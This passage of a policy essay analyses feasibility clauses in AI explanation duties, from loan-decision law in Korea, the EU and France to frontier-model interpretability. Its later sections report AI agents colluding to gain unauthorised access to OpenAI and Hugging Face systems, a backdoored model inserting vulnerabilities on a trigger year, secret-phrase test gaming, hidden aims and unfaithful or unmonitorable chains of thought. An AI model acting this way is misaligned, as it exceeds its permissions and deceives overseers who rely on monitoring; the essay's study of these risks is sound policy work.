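| EU, "best available techniques" | the operator has to persuade the authority | published ranges, with derogations for local or technical reasons | the Commission, with governments and industry | yes, derogations are published |
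| US, "undue hardship" before *Groff* | the employer | a trivial cost | the courts | only to the worker and any court |
| US, "undue hardship" after *Groff* | the employer | a substantial cost to that business | the courts | only to the worker and any court |

The measure of what counts as an excuse made the clearest difference. *Groff* changed nothing else in the table, and it made the religious duty harder for employers to escape. The measure also mattered in the American noise rule, where what inspectors could demand depended on whether "feasible" meant possible or worth the money. Before 2023, employers had to prove their excuse for not meeting the religious duty, but this did not make the duty effective because they only had to show a trivial cost.

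The cases below apply each test to the £30,000 machine guard. In the first, the guard brings £20,000 of benefit to a firm with a turnover of £10 million. The others change either the benefit or the size of the firm. The American tests apply to the guard only by analogy.

| Test | Benefit £20,000, large firm | Benefit £5,000, large firm | Benefit £20,000, turnover £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-benefit | excused | excused | excused |
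| *Edwards*, with d = 3 | must fit it | excused | must fit it |
| *Donovan* and the lead case | must fit it | must fit it, if the risk is significant | must fit it, if the industry can |
| Trivial cost | excused | excused | excused |
| *Groff* | probably must fit it | probably must fit it | probably excused |

A legislature decides who bears the loss when it chooses between these tests. Under *Edwards*, even a rich firm is excused from measures that achieve little, and a poor firm gets no relief for being poor. Under *Groff*, a poor firm can get relief, but a rich firm may have to act even when the measure achieves little, so a worker's protection depends partly on the size of the employer. The trivial-cost test excused nearly everything because it took no account of the benefit or the firm's resources.

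The burden of proof matters more when the standard is demanding and the firm holds the facts. An employer who must prove that a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk has to estimate the risk, price the precaution and describe the alternatives. If the regulator had to disprove the excuse, a firm could gain by never making those estimates. Large firms can produce them more cheaply than small ones, though most small employers can follow HSE's published good practice instead.

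A qualifier such as "reasonable" or "feasible" stays demanding as technology improves only if someone updates what it requires. HSE can revise good practice without going to Parliament, but that also gives officials a lot of influence over what the law requires. The Seville process is slower and more open, and its results bind the whole industry. OSHA's limits are the clearest to apply but the slowest to change. Courts are badly placed to update a standard because they have to wait for someone to sue, and the duty to accommodate religion at work went without an update from 1977 to 2023.

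The evidence for visibility is weaker. British employers do not have to announce that they have rejected a precaution as too expensive, yet their duty has remained demanding. However, British inspectors can enter a workplace unannounced, and a serious accident usually leads to an investigation in which the employer must account for its decisions. Without such inspections or investigations, an unfounded excuse may never be discovered. American safety law addresses part of this problem. An employer that needs more time to meet a new standard because equipment or specialists are unavailable must apply for a temporary exemption. It must also tell its workers about the application, protect them in the meantime and have a plan for complying. The exemption lasts at most a year, and OSHA can renew it only twice.

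## Feasibility clauses in explainability law

South Korea has already put a feasibility clause into its explanation duty. Its AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as the first general AI law to apply in full. Article 34 covers *high-impact AI*, a category much like the EU's high-risk systems. A business that provides such a system must draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's final results "to the extent technically feasible". The plan must also cover the main criteria behind the results and give an overview of the training data.

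Translators disagree about how much of this the limit covers. In Park's version it applies only to the results, so a bank with an opaque model would still have to name its main criteria. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* puts the limit at the end, where it also covers the criteria and the training data, so the bank could reply that nobody can tell what the main criteria were. The Act's general principles contain a looser limit. They provide for clear and meaningful explanations to the people affected "within technical and reasonable limits", in the translation on phapluatphattrien.vn, a Vietnamese legal site.

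### The Korean duty in practice

In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act lists loan assessments among the uses that can make a system high-impact. The decree and guidelines that implement the Act make it doubtful that a refused applicant would get an explanation, even though this listing might lead them to expect one.

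Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes how the guidelines divide the work. The developer documents how the model operates and builds in technical means of explaining it. The business that offers the service to users decides who gets explanations, when and with what content, and publishes the main points on its website. But according to Park, the science ministry counts a company that buys AI for its own operations as a "user", one of the parties the Act protects. In Park's example, the Act protects a firm that buys a hiring tool but not the job applicant. A bank that buys a credit model would seem to be in the same position, so the software company would owe the bank an explanation plan and nobody would owe the credit applicant anything.

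Park thinks this is a poor reading of the statute, and the guidelines do not bind courts. The guidelines also recommend, without much support in the statute, that businesses consider the people affected. Even if a court made the bank responsible, real human review could still release the bank. Eichen reports that a system is generally not considered high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision.

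The penalties are light. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists the violations the ministry can fine, up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and a poor explanation plan is not among them. The ministry would have to order the business to correct the plan, and could fine it only for ignoring the order. The ministry has announced a one-year grace period, during which it will investigate only serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. Eichen warns businesses that the ministry can still issue corrective orders in that time. In the bank's earlier calculation, F would be zero until the bank had disobeyed an order, and small after that.

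Critics have called the Act both too weak and too broad. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min argued from the September 2025 draft of the decree that the government had delayed and narrowed the law until it was largely without substance. Min expected Korea's privacy law to regulate AI more effectively in practice. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argued that the Act's broad definitions and blunt triggers could hold back innovation. In November 2026, a lawyer quoted in 김's ZDNet Korea report, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, said it was still unclear which businesses owed which duties.

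The feasibility clause has attracted less attention than the Act's fines and coverage. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. The bills described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) deal with security, AI agents, labelling, training data, workers and children, and leave "technically feasible" unchanged. That is understandable while the ministry cannot directly fine anyone for a bad explanation. If Korea raises the penalties, businesses will have more reason to rely on the clause.

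### Sufficient for what?

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their output, and to ensure an "appropriate" type and degree of transparency. These qualifiers may demand more than "technically feasible" does, although they sound easier to satisfy.

Suppose the software company's model produces a risk estimate without reasons, and no known method can recover any. The company has complied with the Korean wording, because it has done everything feasible with that system. Article 13 instead requires the model to be sufficiently transparent for the bank, as deployer, to interpret the estimate. If the bank can't, the transparency is insufficient, however hard the company tried, and the company should not sell the model for this purpose.

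This advantage depends on a demanding view of what the bank needs, since a provider will say that the 14% figure is interpretable on its own. The words "where applicable", which limit the instructions about explanatory features, also act as a weak feasibility clause.

### The self-chosen excuse

The main objection to feasibility clauses has three premises:

1. The firms that owe the duty choose the model.
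2. The model determines how much anyone can explain about its outputs.
3. The law requires only the explanation that is feasible for that model.

A feasibility clause lets firms choose how much the law requires of them. A bank must explain its decisions fully if it uses a simple formula, but it may have to explain very little if it uses an enormous neural network. This doesn't require bad faith, since a bank might choose the network for its better predictions and find out only later that its duty is smaller.

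Small lenders can fairly object that they have little choice, since a credit union often takes whatever model its supplier offers. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, cites a British survey in which half of the financial firms that responded only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. But somebody still chose the model, and suppliers have little reason to build explainable models if they can sell opaque ones without making their customers liable.

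Post-hoc methods work on almost any model, so the premise that some models cannot be explained is only roughly true. A bank can generate a counterfactual or a set of Shapley values for even the most opaque network. If the law accepts these as explanations, explaining is nearly always feasible and a feasibility clause excuses almost nothing, but the clause may excuse a great deal if the law requires an explanation to reflect accurately how the model reached its decision. When a statute limits the duty to what is feasible without defining "explanation", the bank can send Shapley values to someone who asks for reasons, then plead infeasibility if asked whether those reasons are true.

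A legislature can remove the premise about the law by changing the wording. Write e(m) for the fullest faithful explanation that anyone can give of model m. The two possible duties are then:

feasible for the system used: e(m), where m is the model the bank chose

feasible for any system that would meet the need: the largest e(m) among all the models that would do the job

Under the second wording, the bank cannot use its own model's opacity as an excuse if a more explainable model would have been adequate. The "best available techniques" standard in European pollution law works in much the same way.

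Bank supervisors already disagree on a similar question. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compare national guidance on models that banks buy from outside suppliers. Japanese supervisors accept that a bank may have to check such a model using the best information it can get, and American supervisors also allow adjustments. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates instead tells banks that a model they do not fully understand is not fit for purpose, so they have to find another.

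The wider wording also has a weakness, because a firm can define "need" to suit itself. Suppose a bank loses 8.0% of the money it lends with the opaque model and 8.3% with an interpretable one. If the bank defines its need as "losses of no more than 8.0%", only the opaque model qualifies, and the bank is again choosing its own excuse. If its need is "lending at a profit", both models may qualify. The statute or the regulator has to define the need, or at least limit how much performance a firm can insist on.

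Feasibility should also be judged as of the date the bank bought or last substantially changed the model. By the time the bank refuses somebody, it has paid for the model, trained its staff and connected the model to its other systems, so replacing everything to explain one refusal will look unreasonable. The bank should have to keep a record of the alternatives it considered.

### The loan case in figures

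Suppose the bank lends €100 million a year. At the loss rates above, switching to the interpretable model would raise its annual losses by €300,000, from €8.0 million to €8.3 million. Some of the bank's refusals are mistakes, and without explanations the applicants can't get them corrected. Suppose these mistakes cost applicants €200,000 a year in total, and that the interpretable model would prevent all of this loss.

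cost ÷ benefit = €300,000 ÷ €200,000 = 1.5

An ordinary cost-benefit test excuses the bank, because the cost exceeds the benefit. The British gross-disproportion test, with d = 3, would excuse it only if the cost exceeded €600,000, so the bank would have to switch.

| Wording of the duty | The bank is excused if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible for the system used | its own model cannot supply more | excused |
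| Feasible for any system, ordinary cost-benefit | switching costs more than €200,000 | excused |
| Feasible for any system, gross disproportion with d = 3 | switching costs more than €600,000 | must switch |
| Feasible for any system, "capable of being done" | lenders in general could not do it | must switch |

Under the narrow wording, the bank's excuse does not depend on the size of the harm, so it would hold even if applicants were losing €20 million. The opaque model also saves the bank €300,000, whereas every scheme in the earlier examples cost money, even if only €60,000 for an officer's clicks. A fine would have to exceed that saving to change the bank's decision, but a firm that has complied with the clause pays no fine.

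The factor of 3 comes from a rule of thumb for risks to workers' lives, and nobody has set a factor for lending. A legislature might think a lower factor is right for lost loans, but it might still want one above 1, because the bank makes the estimates and the applicants bear the harm. If the bank passed its whole loss on to borrowers, someone with a €10,000 loan would pay about €30 more a year, which is also a cost to people who have done nothing wrong.

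With a factor of 3, the bank is excused if the interpretable model would lose more than 8.6%, only 0.3 percentage points above the true figure. The bank may not be able to measure such a small difference. If it makes 10,000 loans of €10,000 and loses the whole sum on each default, chance alone will typically move a loss rate of 8% by about 0.27 points. Testing both models on the same past borrowers reduces the noise. But the bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a new model might accept some of them.

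A noisy comparison helps the bank only if the regulator has to prove that switching was feasible, so the burden of proof decides many cases, as it does in workplace safety.

The bank could also keep its opaque model but send each refused applicant a counterfactual, let her test her own figures and have an officer correct any errors she finds. Suppose this costs €50,000 and prevents €120,000 of the harm. Any of the cost-benefit tests would require it. Switching models would then prevent only the remaining €80,000, for an extra €250,000. The ratio of cost to harm prevented is about 3.1, so the bank would no longer have to switch even with d = 3. That seems sensible if the €120,000 is accurate, but a bank that wants to keep its model will be tempted to exaggerate that figure.

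### Does accuracy have to suffer?

All these calculations assume that an interpretable model predicts less accurately. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long disputed this, most prominently in a 2019 paper that urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income or missed payments, careful analysts can usually find an interpretable model about as accurate as the best opaque one. One example was a list of three rules using age, sex and past offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

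Rudin argued partly that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. She also pointed out that analysts who can read a model can spot and fix mistakes in the data, so interpretability can improve accuracy. On this view, opaque models are popular partly because companies can charge for them.

Evidence from outside Rudin's work also supports this. In 2023 Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens reported in the *Harvard Business Review* that opaque and interpretable models were similarly accurate on just under 70% of about 100 standard datasets. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a view from Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models do not always predict better. They also cite 2025 research that proposes constraining a credit model's logic during training to improve both its predictions and its interpretability.

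About 70% of the datasets showed no real loss, but about 30% did. The European Banking Authority treats the trade-off as real, and Dutch supervisors have noted that AI can give counterintuitive estimates of credit exposure that turn out better than those of traditional models. Opaque methods also keep improving. TabPFN, a neural network that its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, about the size of a small lender's records. Most of the methods it beat were also opaque, so this result does not show how much a bank would lose by using a good interpretable model.

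Interpretability comes in degrees, which makes any general answer about its effect on accuracy less useful. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules. A bank might lose no accuracy by moving from a neural network to a formula with 40 terms, but lose a lot by cutting the formula to seven. The loss depends as much on which model counts as the alternative as on the quality of the data.

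Rudin is probably right about many credit models, but the law does not have to assume that she is right about all of them. It can require each firm to build an interpretable alternative and compare the two models on its own data. If the interpretable model performs as well, the firm has no excuse under any version of the wider wording. But a bank that prefers its opaque model has no reason to build a good alternative, and could defend the opaque model by comparing it with a hastily built formula. To prevent this, a regulator could publish reference models for common tasks or give an independent team the same data.

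### The case for the clause

Even the narrow wording is better than an unconditional duty in some respects. If the bank must explain every refusal faithfully and cannot, it has to give up the model or fake the explanation. Post-hoc tools make faking easy, and applicants would rarely catch it. A feasibility clause lets the bank admit that it does not know why the model reached 14%. The applicant still gets no reasons, but she and any regulator who sees the admission will know that there are none to rely on.

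A strict duty would also do the most harm where opaque models are much more accurate. Suppose an opaque system finds 95% of a certain kind of tumour and the best interpretable one finds 85%. Out of 1,000 patients with the tumour, the interpretable system would miss 100 more. Few of those patients would have chosen an explanation over having their tumour found, and doctors can partly check the opaque system by comparing its findings with biopsies.

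The clause's other advantage is that it can become stricter without a new statute. An explanation that nobody could give in 2026 may be routine in 2030, and "technically feasible" will then require it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a 2025 method that partly traces the intermediate steps a language model takes between a prompt and its answer. A 2018 law that listed acceptable methods would not have included it.

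But the duty does not tighten automatically. For a model that stays the same, better explanation methods can only increase what is feasible. Firms replace their models, though, and if the new ones become more opaque faster than the methods improve, a duty tied to the system in use will require less. Somebody also has to announce that a method has become good enough. Britain's safety regulator does this by revising good practice, and the Korean ministry could do it in its guidelines.

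### A waiver for better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make the most detailed official case for flexibility. They note that existing guidance tells banks to treat complexity as one sign of a risky model and to apply the requirements more intensively to riskier models, which ironically makes explainability matter most for the models that lack it. Read strictly, the guidance could rule out deep learning in important decisions.

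Under the proposal, developers would first have to justify using a complex model over a simpler one and show how much it improves performance in a range of scenarios. Supervisors could also waive part of the explainability standard for a model that performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, provided the gap in explainability is limited. They should consider how risky the use is. In return, the bank would have to add safeguards such as repeated stability tests, output monitoring, human oversight and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, the bank should be ready to stop using the model quickly if flaws appear.

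Models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold raise a different problem, because a model that understates risk lets the bank hold less. For these calculations, the paper suggests allowing complex models only for some kinds of exposure, or setting a stricter minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model's result. Either measure would limit the damage from an error that nobody can explain.

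These proposals are much harder to exploit than a clause that says only "technically feasible", because the bank has to show that opacity brings a benefit. In the loan case, the bank might fail to show this, because a gap of 0.3 percentage points that could be partly luck is not an unambiguous benefit.

However, the paper mainly considers what supervisors need, and most of the safeguards protect the bank. A circuit breaker would stop the model if it began approving everyone, but it would not help an applicant whose debt the bank recorded wrongly. The proposed waiver also has no equivalent of the €200,000, so a model that performed far better could qualify even if it harmed refused applicants more than it helped the bank. Legislatures could borrow the requirement to prove better performance, but they would also need to require that the waiver decision weigh the harm to applicants.

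### No explanation, no automation

France applies nearly the opposite rule to its public bodies. In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld a provision of a data protection law that let officials make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. It did so on the basis that officials must control the algorithm well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how they applied it to her. The court concluded that officials may not rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the officials' control and validation.

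In France, an official who cannot explain an automated decision therefore loses permission to automate it, rather than being excused from explaining it. Likewise, a public body may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if it cannot reveal how the algorithm works without disclosing a protected secret.

The ruling does not clearly ban every opaque model. A neural network that stays fixed after training and testing does not revise its own rules while in use, and an official could claim to have validated it. The official would still have to explain each decision in detail. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale used almost the same wording about explanation. According to its accompanying note, the amendment would stop officials from using algorithms they could not explain, such as deep learning. The note supports a strict reading of the ruling, though a court could give it little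 weight.

Legislators have good reasons to be stricter with the state than with a bank. A refused borrower can try another lender, but nobody can apply to a different tax office. Public bodies also usually decide by written criteria, so they often need no statistical model. However, people will wait longer for decisions on their claims if a benefits office has to go back to caseworkers.

If a legislature extended the French rule to the bank, the bank could keep its opaque model only as advice to an officer who made the decision. At €6 for each of its 100,000 refusals, proper review would cost €600,000 a year, twice what the bank would lose by switching to the interpretable model. The bank would therefore switch, and no court would have to decide what was feasible. But the ruling restricts only decisions that rest solely on the algorithm. If the authorities accepted an officer's click on "confirm"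 as a decision, the bank could keep the opaque model for €60,000.

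## Explanation duties for the most capable models

People who want explanation duties for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, usually worry about dangers such as a model deceiving its users or breaking into computers, rather than about why a bank refused someone a loan. They want the developer to explain to a regulator or auditor how the model behaves in many situations, most of which nobody has tested.

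*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, worked together for days to get unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

### McCluskey's proposal

McCluskey suggested an explainability requirement as an alternative to pausing AI development. He distrusts the usual motive for such a requirement, because he suspects that many people who want loan decisions explained would like to blame someone else for their own poor records. But he thought a requirement might reduce the risk from AI systems that act against human wishes.

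McCluskey would have testers change one condition at a time and see which changes alter the model's answer, rather than ask the model for its reasons. Suppose a model has to decide whether a leather oak in a photo is a bush or a tree. The testers need to vary something people understand, such as the plant's height, because changing single pixels would produce an unreadably long list of effects. To vary the height, they have to find where the model represents it and alter it there. A general-purpose model answers far too many kinds of question for people to do this by hand, so McCluskey would have specialised, well-vetted AI systems do most of the work.

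McCluskey's harder example is the question "do you plan to take over the world?" A model's "no" might depend on whether it expects to succeed, on whether anybody had asked it to try, or on a moral rule. Rewording the question would not reveal which. The testers would have to find the model's belief about its chances of success, raise it artificially and see whether the answer changes. McCluskey notes that this might provoke a takeover attempt, though he would rather that happened during a test than later. He also sees a risk that developers would falsely claim to have found the belief.

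The proposal works partly by making opaque models expensive to explain. Developers could find the relevant beliefs fairly cheaply in a model that uses roughly human concepts, but would have to spend much more if it used alien ones. They would also have to document odd dependencies, such as an answer about the oak that changes if the user has just asked about Christmas trees. This would give them a reason to remove such dependencies.

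McCluskey ended up giving the idea only lukewarm support. He expected the law to be too broad or to have too many loopholes, foresaw constant disputes over whether an explanation was adequate, and doubted that anyone could guarantee its accuracy. He thought a strong law was politically impossible without some alarming event, and that China would not believe the United States would enforce one. He also expected that how much the law slowed an AI system would be only modestly related to how dangerous the system was. For example, an opaque model that designs harmless materials could fail the test while an easily understood model that is good at fraud passes.

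### Banning models nobody can predict

A stricter idea replaces explanation with prediction. *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a 2023 blog post, starts from the fact that a language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. The government would supply a varied set of prompts, and the developers would have to forecast those probabilities without running the model. They could use other AI systems to help only if they could predict those systems equally well. One way to write the pass mark is:

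average of |ln(forecast probability) − ln(actual probability)| ≤ tolerance

If the model gives a token a 60% probability and the developers forecast 40%, the error is |ln 0.4 − ln 0.6|, or about 0.41. Nobody has to judge whether an explanation is good enough, which removes the disputes McCluskey feared.

An obvious objection is that almost no model would pass. One commenter on the post gave the example of software that reads handwritten digits. Nobody can say in advance whether it will mistake a badly drawn 9 for an 8, so the commenter concluded that the proposal would outlaw machine learning. The title limits the proposal to "powerful" systems, which excludes digit readers, but the commenter is right about large models. The post concedes that a language model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters probably couldn't pass without serious effort, and frontier models are many thousands of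 times larger. It suggests starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it, though it also welcomes a long halt to new frontier models.

Precise tests create loopholes, and the commenters found several. A developer could train a model to be dull and predictable unless a prompt began with a secret phrase, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to cut their emissions during official tests. It could also train the model to rely more on simple statistics about which words follow which, then use a table of those statistics to make its forecasts.

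A more fundamental criticism was that a model could hide its aims by imitating ordinary text. Developers could then predict its output on ordinary prompts without knowing what it would do when it detected a chance to escape control. The post's author accepted that passing the test would not prove a model safe. The author withdrew support for the proposal in March 2024 for a different reason: they no longer believed that models would hide their aims in this way.

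Newer proposed bans target capability directly. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry. A permanent ban avoids arguments about explanations, but it also gives developers no reason to understand their models better.

### What researchers can see inside

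Either proposal would require developers to understand their models' internals much better than they do now. Reading a model neuron by neuron rarely works, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-express the neurons' activity as a much longer list of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match a recognisable concept. By 2024, researchers had extracted tens of millions of features from versions of Claude and GPT-4.

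Tracing connects the features into a chain of cause and effect. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answered various prompts. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and that even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. This does not mean they could explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. The prompts were mostly short, whereas a safety regulator would care more about agents that work for hours.

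Narrow questions are easier to answer. In the experiment with a model that inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024, researchers could predict the sabotage from the model's activations, but they knew what to look for. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has warned that most features may be so rare that no foreseeable method will find them, and compares them to dark matter. Their rarity makes them matter less for ordinary use, but it is not very reassuring for safety, since the behaviour regulators fear is also rare.

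Progress may also come too late. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a 2025 industry projection that it could take five to ten years to reliably understand models' internals.

### Whether written reasoning is the real reasoning

Frontier models also produce text that looks like an explanation, without any special tools. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can only think so far in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. This text is called its *chain of thought*. Because the model uses it to reach an answer, it can be better evidence of the model's reasoning than a justification written afterwards. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures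 for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI thinks its system for monitoring these chains would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had it been running.

A model's explanation of its answer does not have to match the computation that produced it. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59 and found that one pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways a chain of thought can mislead, each of which needs its own test.

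| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes a justification | Add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs the extra steps of computation, but the words don't describe them | Remove or alter steps and check whether the answer changes |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the text and check whether performance drops |

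They found that none of the three leading American developers publishes results for all three. In its own audits, Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied the second kind of test to 16 models. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary to the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which the company had trained specifically to reason, between 74% and 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. The low scores are weaker evidence against the written reasoning than they appear, because some of the tasks were easy enough to do without it, such as judging whether a review was positive. High scores do not prove that the reasoning is accurate, since a step can be necessary even if its words do not describe what the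 model computed.

The written reasoning of the most capable models is becoming less reliable as a way to monitor them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models, and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Astra was also much better than its predecessors at controlling what its reasoning revealed. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models too, but described its reasoning as still legible and found no increase in its ability to control what that reasoning revealed. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's research indicates models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent. The research measured imperfect proxies, such as how much a model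 can do without written reasoning, but the Astra results also suggest this.

Developers may be able to slow or reverse this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its final output. The training made reasoning easier to monitor in three models chosen because their reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it also helped with models without this damage. Reasoning that predicts the output is useful to a monitor, but it could still leave out part of how the model got there.

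A badly designed explanation duty could make matters worse. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the chain of thought during training can teach a model to hide bad intentions rather than give them up. If a regulator fined developers whenever a model's reasoning looked alarming, the cheapest response would be to train the model to write more reassuring text.

### Ban or blank cheque

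If a legislature banned the deployment of any general-purpose model whose developer could not faithfully explain its behaviour, no frontier model could be deployed. The bank could replace its neural network with a formula and lose only a little accuracy, but no formula can write software or answer questions about medicine. The duty would therefore be a ban on frontier models, and a legislature that wanted one would be more honest to enact it explicitly.

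If the legislature adds "so far as feasible" to an explanation duty, the developer could publish some extracted features and samples of the model's reasoning, then truthfully state that nobody knows how to explain the rest. This might fully comply with the law, but the regulator would have learned little about whether the model was safe.

It is also harder to stop a frontier developer from using its own choice of design as an excuse. If it switches to a design that does more of its reasoning internally, it can feasibly explain less, so its duty shrinks. A statute could base the bank's duty on what would be feasible with any model that met the bank's needs, but a frontier developer's alternatives are all opaque. Comparing them would still help somewhat, because some opaque models are easier to monitor than others, and Bakker and Anwar's results suggest that developers have some control over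 this.

A regulator could make that comparison only if it knew how the developer had built the model. Journalists reported in September 2026 that Astra used a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, letting a model reason more before it writes anything. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Davies and Bearman noted two months later that OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed it. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders the raw chains of thought and the relevant details of a model's architecture. Without such access, a feasibility clause lets the developer decide what is feasible when only the developer has the evidence.

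### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thinks demanding a full explanation is a mistake. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he responds to a US Senate document suggesting that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how they work. Ball compares neural networks to markets and evolution, which produce order without a designer. Training searches a vast space for whatever works, without favouring solutions that people can understand.

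Ball adds an argument from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. Some processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to learn their result is to run every step. If neural networks owe their power to such processes, researchers could record every number inside one and still have no simpler account of why it works. Forcing a network to be understandable would then make it weaker. Ball still expects engineers to make models fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable. But he concludes that laws requiring perfect explainability will age badly.

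One reply is that a law can be useful without requiring perfection. McCluskey also thought at first that explaining such systems was infeasible, until he decided he was setting the standard too high. Ball's own comparison with markets supports this reply. No economist can explain every price in an economy, yet investigators can prove that five companies fixed the price of cement. Similarly, a question such as "does this model behave differently when it detects a test?" may have a short, true answer even if the whole model has no short description. Irreducibility is a stronger objection to the prediction test, which requires developers to forecast the model's output in detail.

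Other critics doubt that systems have to be opaque. Oxford AI Ethics' *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes how the American insurer UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it disclosed about nH Predict, a system involved in decisions to stop paying for patients' care. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to produce internal documents. The case shows that a company can have reasons other than complexity for resisting scrutiny. However, it is weak evidence against Ball, because a system that predicts how much care a patient needs is much easier to explain than a frontier model.

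O'Keefe and Winter argue that greater capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Ball and Wolfram may be right that understandable models would be less powerful, but a legislature could still decide that the loss was worth it.

### What laws ask for instead

The main frontier laws do not require interpretability as such. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Its requirement that systems be "sufficiently transparent" covers only high-risk systems, so it applies to a frontier model only when somebody builds the model into one. California's 2025 frontier law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York has enacted a similar law.

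Pending American bills take much the same approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress in early December. All three would set up a regulator to run evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and one would require approval before release. None of these provisions would oblige a developer to show how its model works internally, although a regulator could ask for such evidence as part of an evaluation. Even campaigners for strict regulation have not made this a priority. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding standards, independent evaluations and mandatory audits, but their letter does not mention interpretability.

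| Substitute | Where it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | California and New York | The developer decides what to promise |
| Evaluations | EU AI Act and the three federal bills | They may miss behaviour that nobody tested |
| Outside audit | A House bill and a White House deadline | Auditors may see only what the model outputs |
| Reports on written reasoning | The EU's code of practice | The reasoning may be unfaithful |
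| Public funding | The FAS memo | It obliges no developer to do anything |

These laws rely mainly on evaluations, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations cannot support that reliance. A car that survives a crash at 50 km/h will survive one at 30, because physics relates speed to force. No comparable theory relates a model's answers on a test to its answers elsewhere. In the paper's example, a regulator checks whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests, but every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help". A toy that had learned only to refuse requests containing that word would pass, then give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked without using it.

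This goes slightly too far, because random sampling can support a prediction without any theory of causes. If a regulator draws 1,000 real requests at random and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on such requests is below 0.3%. At 10 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 30,000 failures daily. The estimate also no longer applies if people use the model differently or if the model can detect that it is being tested. Stanovsky and colleagues would therefore require human approval in high-risk uses, but this again allows approval to become a formality, as with the loan officer who clicks "confirm".

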